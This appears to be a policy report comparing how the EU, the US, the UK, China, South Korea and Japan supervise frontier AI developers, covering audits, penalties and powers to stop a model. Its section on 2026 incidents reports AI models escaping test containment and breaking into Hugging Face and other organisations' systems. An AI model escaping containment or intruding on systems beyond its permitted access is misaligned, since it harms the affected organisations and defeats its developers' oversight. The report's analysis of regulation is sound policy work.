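*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that at the end of July 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice. xAI, which Soares calls X, had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed. All eight companies must follow the AI Act, and the Code mainly affects how they show that they do.

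| | Full signatories | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security duties | Can show compliance by following the Code | The same | Must show compliance in its own way |
| Documentation and copyright duties | Can show compliance by following the Code | Must show compliance in its own way | The same as xAI |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The same | "Without undue delay", the Act's own wording |
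| Scrutiny to expect | More trust from the Commission | Probably more questions on documentation and copyright | More requests, asking for more detail |

The Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in companies that sign the code of practice, and that other companies should expect more information requests. Signing therefore makes supervision more predictable, but it commits a company to detailed promises that the AI Office can check. If Anthropic, which signed, reported the theft of its weights after three weeks, the Office could point to the code's five-day deadline. Meta did not sign, so the Office would have to argue that the same three weeks was an "undue" delay.

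A signatory that breaks the Code has not necessarily broken the Act, since the Code is only one way to comply. But it loses its simplest proof of compliance, and the Commission could ask why the company abandoned a measure it had accepted as suitable. Article 101 does not specify whether a company's commitments under the Code should raise or lower a fine. They would most naturally help a signatory that made an honest mistake, and do little for one that promised a test and secretly skipped it.

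### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

The Commission's first enforcement test came from break-ins by AI models in summer 2026. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broke into other organisations' systems.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office called each one a "Simple request for information" but asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they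 monitor use after release. Some providers of advanced models did not receive these questions because the AI Office had already been in close dialogue with them. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether the Office sent new requests in October or whether the news was only that OpenAI and Anthropic had received the August requests. Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as before.

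Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they affected any organisations based in the EU.

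The incidents also raised questions about the duty to report. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the Commission as a serious incident. Hennis doubts that the Act required this (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). Herbosch, a member of the scientific panel that advises the Commission, argues that it did, but warns that future incidents may not qualify (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026).

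A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on a later security incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. OpenAI may therefore have broken the rule, or it may have reasonably concluded that the rule did not apply.

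### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models when the break-ins happened, so the exemption is their most obvious defence.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He said the law's drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a company put an agent into service when the agent got out by itself.

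A Commission official, speaking anonymously, offered a different interpretation. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in there affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains well why Europeans should care about the incident, but it is a weaker guide to what the law covers because it makes a developer's liability depend partly on luck. If two laboratories contained their agents equally badly and only one agent escaped, the Act would apply to only one laboratory, although both had taken the same risk. The official's test would also cover OpenAI but not Anthropic if none of the organisations that Claude entered had a connection to the EU market.

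The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it would be odd to apply it to an agent's unplanned break-in to live computer systems, even though the break-in happens in the real world.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then focus on what the company did before the escape, such as how it judged the danger and what containment it chose, which avoids the problem of luck. This argument would be strongest if the escaped model was already on sale in the EU, because a provider must keep assessing such a model after release. It would be harder to apply to OpenAI's internal-only research model, unless the Commission can rely on Pistillo's arguments that the Act covers internal use.

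Scannell has the stronger argument about the exemption's wording where a model was still in testing and had never been on the market. But the Commission may not need to win that argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in the EU. It can ask about those models' security and monitoring, and it can fine either company for a misleading answer. A weakness that let a test model escape might also affect models already on the market.

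The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, after the duties had begun to apply but before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI could argue that a fine for conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a security flaw that the company had left unfixed.

### Staff, speed and political pressure

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July. The regulation and compliance team had 34 and the AI safety team had 38. Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety. If the safety team were divided evenly among the eight developers in the comparison above, each developer would have fewer than five people assigned to it, while METR has six at Anthropic alone.

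The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 staff in total. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The scientific panel and outside experts can add knowledge, but regular staff still have to write the requests, read the replies and defend the decisions in court. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the Office should therefore concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

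The closest precedent for enforcing the AI Act is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the Commission enforces directly against the largest online platforms. Their main duties began to apply in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw these cases. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have moved about as fast under the AI Act.

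The DSA allows larger fines, up to 6% of turnover, and the Commission had a bigger team for it, with years of experience in competition law. Even so, none of the early proceedings led to a fine within the first year. A similar delay would matter more in AI, where a developer may have replaced the model several times by then. For frontier models, early use of information requests, interim measures and binding commitments would probably improve safety more than a large fine years later.

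American opposition may also make the Commission more cautious. Most of the developers that the AI Office supervises most closely are American. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Before the AI Office's powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission's leaders in a letter to use them "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation helped write the letter, expects the first three to six months of enforcement, a period ending by 2 February 2027, to set the tone for years.

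## Enforcement and audit duties in the United States

State attorneys general can sue developers under the new frontier AI laws, but for much smaller sums than the European Commission can fine them. Federal and state officials can also use older laws against companies that mislead their customers. No American official has the Commission's power to order tests of a frontier model and fine its developer a share of worldwide turnover. Several federal proposals would go further, but Congress has enacted none of them.

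### Penalties under the state laws

In California, New York and Illinois, the state attorney general enforces the frontier AI law. California's SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois Act, as passed by the General Assembly, gives private citizens no right to sue, so anyone harmed by a model there would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

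The Illinois penalty covers missing or defective documents, misleading statements about catastrophic risk, skipped audits, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. It applies only to large frontier developers, even though smaller ones must also publish reports and disclose incidents. California's penalty clause has the same gap, so a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue could break the law in both states by hiding a serious incident and not face these penalties.

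For a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue, the Illinois Act's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.05% of that revenue, while the EU's ceiling would be about $60 million. The Act doesn't specify whether a breach that lasts for months is one violation or many, so how a prosecutor counts violations could matter more than the cap. It also gives the attorney general no power to take a model off the market.

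California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 in the eleven months since it took effect. New York and Illinois cannot yet enforce their laws, which start on 1 January 2027. The lack of cases is little evidence of how well developers comply, because the incident reports that might prompt a case are confidential.

### Illinois's annual audit

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. Its bill passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk, and the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The Act generally takes effect in 2027, but under the statute the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

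From then on, the company must "annually retain" an auditor. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a developer that hires one late in 2028 might not have a report to publish until 2029.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, issue transparency reports, send summaries of internal-use risks to the state and avoid misleading statements. Incident reporting to the state and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit need not cover them. The auditor also does not have to judge whether the framework would control the risk. If a company promises only "appropriate" testing, the auditor can confirm that some testing took place and find the company compliant.

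Auditors need no licence, but they must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that led to false pollution readings in Gujarat. The developer can also hire a different firm the next year.

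The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not expressly mention interviews with staff or direct access to models. An auditor could argue that a model is "material", but settling this in the contract would be safer.

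The final report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls. It also covers the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

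The Act entitles the attorney general only to a version of the report with the permitted redactions, even on request. But it exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit. Without an unredacted copy, an official who suspects that a redaction hides a breach would have to trust the company's explanation for the redaction.

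Despite these limits, the audit could make the law much easier to enforce. Violating a framework is punishable in itself, so an auditor who records a material deviation has already documented much of what a prosecutor would need to prove. This also gives developers a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor.

A developer could eventually meet Illinois requirements by following federal rules. The state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that has substantially equivalent or stricter requirements on incident reporting and outside audits. A developer that opts for the federal rules and then breaks them also violates the Illinois Act. No federal law currently requires such audits.

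### False safety claims under consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on a false safety claim without a frontier AI law because it enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and would matter to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive, and a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

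A developer might advertise that outside experts test every model for biological risk before release, then skip the test for one model. The claim is specific, a customer might choose the product because of it, and the test records would show that it is false. The FTC would find it much harder to challenge a claim like "we take safety seriously", because it contains no specific promise.

The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A subpoena compels a company to produce evidence but does not accuse it of anything. The FTC reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received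 similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It more often obtains an order governing future conduct, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such orders can include outside checks, as in the FTC's 2011 settlement with Google over its Buzz social network, which required independent privacy assessments every two years for 20 years. A similar order could subject a frontier developer to regular safety audits without any new law.

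State attorneys general can sue AI developers under their states' consumer laws. Eight sued OpenAI on 14 October, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". These cases concern harm to users rather than catastrophic risk, but they show that states can sue a developer under general law before anyone brings a case under a specialised one.

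### The June executive order

President Trump's June 2026 executive order on the security of frontier models led to the voluntary, classified tests of hacking abilities but created no comparable means of enforcement. A developer can legally refuse to take part, and the scheme gives officials no power to block a release.

Consumer law could still apply to what a participant says about the tests. If a developer falsely told customers that its model had passed, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. However, proving in public that the statement was false would be difficult because the tests are classified.

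### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill numbered H.R. 9925. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July, and Democrat Lori Trahan was among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require every frontier developer to publish transparency reports and report incidents, and would add outside checks for two tiers of larger companies.

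Its compliance audit closely follows the Illinois wording. The separate assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a federally licensed private body, would address the question that Illinois leaves out.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | "Large": over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | "Very large": over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
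| Main question | Has the company met its framework and disclosure duties? | Has the company followed its framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Assessor | Qualified third party, no licence | Qualified third party, no licence | Licensed IVO |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | Same as for the compliance audit |
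| Frequency | Every year | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Maximum penalty on the developer | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up that escapes the heavier state duties, as long as it had some sales. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion but earned only $40 million over the three years would avoid both checks. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend the law to smaller training runs if training became more efficient.

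Daily penalties would also change a developer's incentives. A company with $2 billion in revenue that refused an audit for 60 days could owe $60 million, as much as the EU's ceiling. The bill's general penalty covers every frontier developer, including the smaller companies that fall into a gap in the state laws.

An IVO would send its full report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, at the same time. If the IVO kept its drafts to itself, the developer could not negotiate changes before the government saw the report. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

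The IVO would also have to file a supplemental report within seven days if a new capability or other information invalidated an earlier conclusion. This would put into law the principle that an audit finding should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The bill is weakest in what it requires after an unfavourable opinion. It penalises a developer that refuses access or does not respond to a report, but does not itself require the developer to follow the IVO's recommendations or achieve adequate mitigation. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Without strong rules, a developer could publish the criticism, explain that it disagrees and keep selling the model, unless the risk was imminent.

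### Benefits against catastrophic risk

An IVO would judge adequacy by whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The simplest mathematical reading is:

B > p × H

B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and H is the harm it would cause. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. A second model with the same expected harm but only $5 billion in expected benefits fails.

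The test gives assessors a legal standard for how much risk is too much, which the state laws and the EU's Code of Practice lack. But it allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if its customers enjoy the benefits while everyone else bears the risk. It also compares only total benefits with total risks, so the first model would pass even without a $10 million safeguard that would halve its risk and reduce the expected harm by $5 billion. A test that also required every safeguard worth more than its cost would be stricter and, in this example, plainly better.

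The larger difficulty is estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of past ones to base an estimate on. Two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one put the probability at 0.1% and the other at 10%. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to narrow such differences by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

### Licensing the assessors and protecting them from lawsuits

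To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

The second condition could be hard to meet. For example, METR's free model access and its staff's social ties to AI companies could count against it. The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. An organisation that failed them could not subcontract for a licensed IVO instead, because subcontractors would have to meet the same rules. The sponsors evidently expect IVOs to be scarce, since the bill requires annual reports to Congress on their number and whether they have enough capacity. Very large developers would not need an assessment until a year after the first suitable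 IVO was licensed.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or relied on obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified lacked acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to act. This rule would discourage lenient assessments, but it would also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by recommending every conceivable precaution.

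Anthropic has instead proposed letting evaluators work without a licence, in a confidential draft bill that it had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Without licensing, small specialist groups could start sooner, and officials could not exclude an evaluator whose findings they disliked. But developers could choose evaluators whose competence nobody had checked, and experience with other company-paid auditors suggests that some would use that freedom badly. A licensing system that required officials to publish their reasons for each refusal or revocation would address most of the worry about political interference.

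The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the federal law that shields makers of emergency medical countermeasures, such as vaccines.

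The argument for the shield is that a non-profit with a few dozen staff could not pay damages for a disaster that killed thousands, and might refuse the work if it faced that liability. Victims could still sue the developer, which the shield does not cover. The objection is that a careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its licence. Making IVOs liable up to a fixed, insurable amount would give them more reason to be careful.

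### Trade secrets

Both the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act let developers redact trade secrets from published reports. Companies such as Anthropic want to keep rivals from learning how to speed up their own research, but redaction reduces transparency most when the company alone decides what counts as a trade secret.

The federal bill improves on Illinois's Act in its handling of redactions. If the US attorney general or a participating state's attorney general requested it, the Under Secretary could read an IVO's full report and decide whether a redaction was justified. The IVO could not request a review, though it is the party most likely to know that a redaction hides something important. The bill is less clear about the compliance audit. One clause entitles federal officials to a redacted report on request, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary the full text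 of any publication they redact.

### Stopping a dangerous model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, sale or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip that step in an emergency. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings.

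Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, unless the company challenged the law's constitutionality. Violating either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could face up to ten years in prison. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not evade the order by distilling the banned model into a new one.

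Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, officials could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. Requiring a judge's approval first would protect developers from officials who were mistaken or wanted to punish a company, but the block could come too late if the model's weights were about to become public. The FRONTIER Act's approach of acting before a court reviews the order suits an emergency better, though 45 days is a long time to wait for a court. Having a judge review a provisional order within a few days would keep most of the speed and leave less room for abuse.

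The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president therefore could not use the voluntary hacking tests to block releases on that ground.

### Federal law in place of state law

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft had a single IVO "audit and assessment" that covered both compliance and adequacy, and it set its main tiers by revenue rather than spending. It also had a section on retaliation against whistleblowers, which the FRONTIER Act lacks.

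Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

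The July bill would override fewer kinds of state law, but the override would have no time limit. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. This ban would almost certainly cover Illinois's audit requirement, although a state could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not "new". General consumer law and laws to protect children would still apply, and California's whistleblower protections appear to fall outside these three subjects. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue for federal penalties, but a case by the US attorney general over the same violations would take precedence.

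Obernolte argues that developers need clear national rules, and the sponsors' summary presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulation. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes an emerging patchwork. But the three existing laws are weak evidence of a patchwork. DLA Piper (2026) finds them very similar in scope and substance except for Illinois's audit, and two of the companies that would have to pay for that audit supported it.

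The stronger argument for a federal law is that it could require licensed experts to assess whether a developer's precautions are adequate and let officials stop a dangerous model, which no state has done. Replacing state law makes sense if the federal law includes these measures. If Congress weakened them but still overrode state law, developers would face less scrutiny than the states already require. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, and the company told The Next Web that the wording was "not precise enough" and would change.

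None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. The June text was only a draft for comment, and Anthropic's is a company proposal that it has promised to revise. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

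## Supervision in the United Kingdom, China, South Korea and Japan

Of these four countries, only China requires companies to pass a government check before offering generative models to the public, and that check deals mainly with content. South Korea has binding safety duties for the most powerful models but has mostly put off enforcing them. The UK relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, and Japan relies on official guidance.

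### The United Kingdom

British law does not require a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, test a model before release or report a dangerous incident. General laws on data protection, consumer rights and online safety apply to a developer's products, but they were not written to control a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

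*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. The government's evidence therefore consists largely of what developers agree to show the institute. The committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. If they disagree, the institute can warn ministers that the safeguards are weak, but the company can still release the model immediately.

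Keeping this access takes constant negotiation. The AI minister told Parliament in October that the government had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government to retain it (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). By then, the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could make some requirements compulsory. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment on AI-related cyber risks on 19 October, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to follow. Elle Smith, who opposes the clause, reads it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. Even on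 this reading, the bill would not be a general safety law for frontier models, because it is about protecting essential services.

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include any general chatbot, need a security assessment and registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The Measures do not cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the public, so a laboratory can run a powerful model internally without registering it.

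The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out what the assessment should contain in a 2024 technical document. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over the subject in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, the provider looks for 31 listed risks in its training data and its model's answers:

- It checks at least 4,000 training samples by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
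- It keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- It tests the model on questions it should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions.

The provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. If it does its own, at least three people must sign the report, including the company's legal representative. The provider then applies through the CAC's provincial office, submitting the report with its test questions, blocked keywords and rules for labelling data. Officials can examine the model as well as the paperwork. The TC260 text is more precise than most Western safety frameworks because it gives sample sizes and pass marks that a second tester could apply.

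Most of those pass marks do not measure catastrophic risk. The 31 risks include subverting state power, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of privacy, but no item specifically covers help with a biological weapon or loss of control over a model. The 90% mark would also be far too low for such dangers, since a model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The same document tells providers to watch for models that can deceive people or replicate themselves, and for misuse in making malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

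The second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends countermeasures. But the framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores its advice on weapons does not face a penalty for that alone. Chinese officials have evidently considered catastrophic risk, but have not yet made addressing it a condition of registration.

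The authorities can warn a provider that breaks the Interim Measures or order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend its service if it refuses or the case is serious. Fines come under other laws, including the amended Cybersecurity Law, which has been in force since January 2026 and allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases. A company that depends on Chinese users would lose much more from a suspension.

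### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act sets separate duties for "high-performance" AI (the most powerful systems) and "high-impact" AI (systems that companies use in sensitive areas such as healthcare). A system can fall into both categories, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

The high-performance duties are the ones aimed at frontier developers. A system must have used at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, the same figure as in the American state laws. It must also meet criteria on its technical level and its risk, which lets the Ministry of Science and ICT exclude a large model. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no model anywhere yet met all the conditions.

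Under Article 32, the developer of a high-performance system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The ministry can demand documents, inspect the company and order it to correct a breach. The Act does not require an outside audit or the ministry's approval before release, so the ministry begins with what the developer reports, much as the EU's AI Office does.

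Fines in South Korea go up to 30 million won, about $20,000, according to Park (2026). For the developer in the earlier examples, with $2 billion in revenue, that is 0.001% of a year's revenue. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists offences that include failing to appoint a required domestic representative, defying a corrective order and refusing an inspection. A developer that skips its risk assessment therefore gets a chance to do it late before it faces a fine.

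Even these fines are mostly on hold. According to the US International Trade Administration, the ministry is also deferring investigations during a grace period of at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. This exception lets the ministry investigate after a disaster but does little to prevent one. It might not cover near misses, which are often the best warning a regulator can get.

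The grace period is due to end in January 2027. In December, the Korea Enterprises Federation asked the government to extend it, arguing that fines would cause confusion while the detailed criteria remain unsettled (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). A study group convened by the ministry has drafted changes that would revise the Act's terminology and keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum, according to 박 (2026), in *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥…에이전트는 현재 법제로*.

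### Japan

Japan's AI promotion law of June 2025 is mostly addressed to the government. The official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), has chapters on basic measures, a national AI plan and a strategic headquarters, but none on penalties. Businesses "shall cooperate" with the government's measures, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*.

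The Act does not specify what a frontier developer must hand over. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice. In January 2026, for example, it asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. A company that refuses such a request does not break a specific safety duty under the Act, but it risks its reputation, and officials can still use other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

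Japan also has an AI safety institute and voluntary guidelines for business, and its companies can answer the questionnaire for the Hiroshima code. The Act's review clause allows the government to take further measures if cooperation fails.

### Reaching developers at home and abroad

All four governments have a way to deal with foreign developers, though in two of them it consists mainly of asking.

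| Country | Developer based abroad | Developer based there |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No local representative or licence; the institute negotiates access | The same; Google DeepMind's London head office gives the institute no extra power |
| China | Must register a public service; the authorities can have a non-compliant one blocked | Must register a public service; the authorities can inspect and suspend it |
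| South Korea | Must appoint a local representative above certain revenue or user thresholds | The ministry deals with the company directly |
| Japan | The Act is silent, but parliamentary debates indicated that it applies, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* | Must cooperate with government measures |

In South Korea, a foreign AI developer's local representative submits its safety results and serves as the ministry's contact. A company must appoint one if it has more than 1 trillion won in total revenue, more than 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day. The ministry's plans would cover OpenAI and Google, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* (2025). A foreign company could find it cheaper to pay the fine than to keep a representative, although refusing would damage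 its relations with the ministry.

Access to the Chinese market gives regulators much more leverage, but mostly over Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the CAC has no market access to withhold from them. In its 2024 document, TC260 also told app makers that build on another company's model to use a registered one. A Shanghai start-up therefore couldn't offer an unregistered American model to the public under its own name.

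The UK might exert some control over foreign developers through their customers. Smith writes that if an energy company used a foreign model, the cyber bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. Separate amendments from August would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier on national security grounds, according to Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. This power would give the government some bargaining power with developers, but an order to hospitals and power stations would not affect ordinary subscribers. The minister could also keep the supplier's name secret, and other customers would then not learn of the risk.

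### When an update can suddenly hack

Suppose a developer updates its chatbot in March 2027, two weeks after finding in its own tests that the new version can break into a company's network without human help. For China, the developer in this example has to be a Chinese company with an equivalent model.

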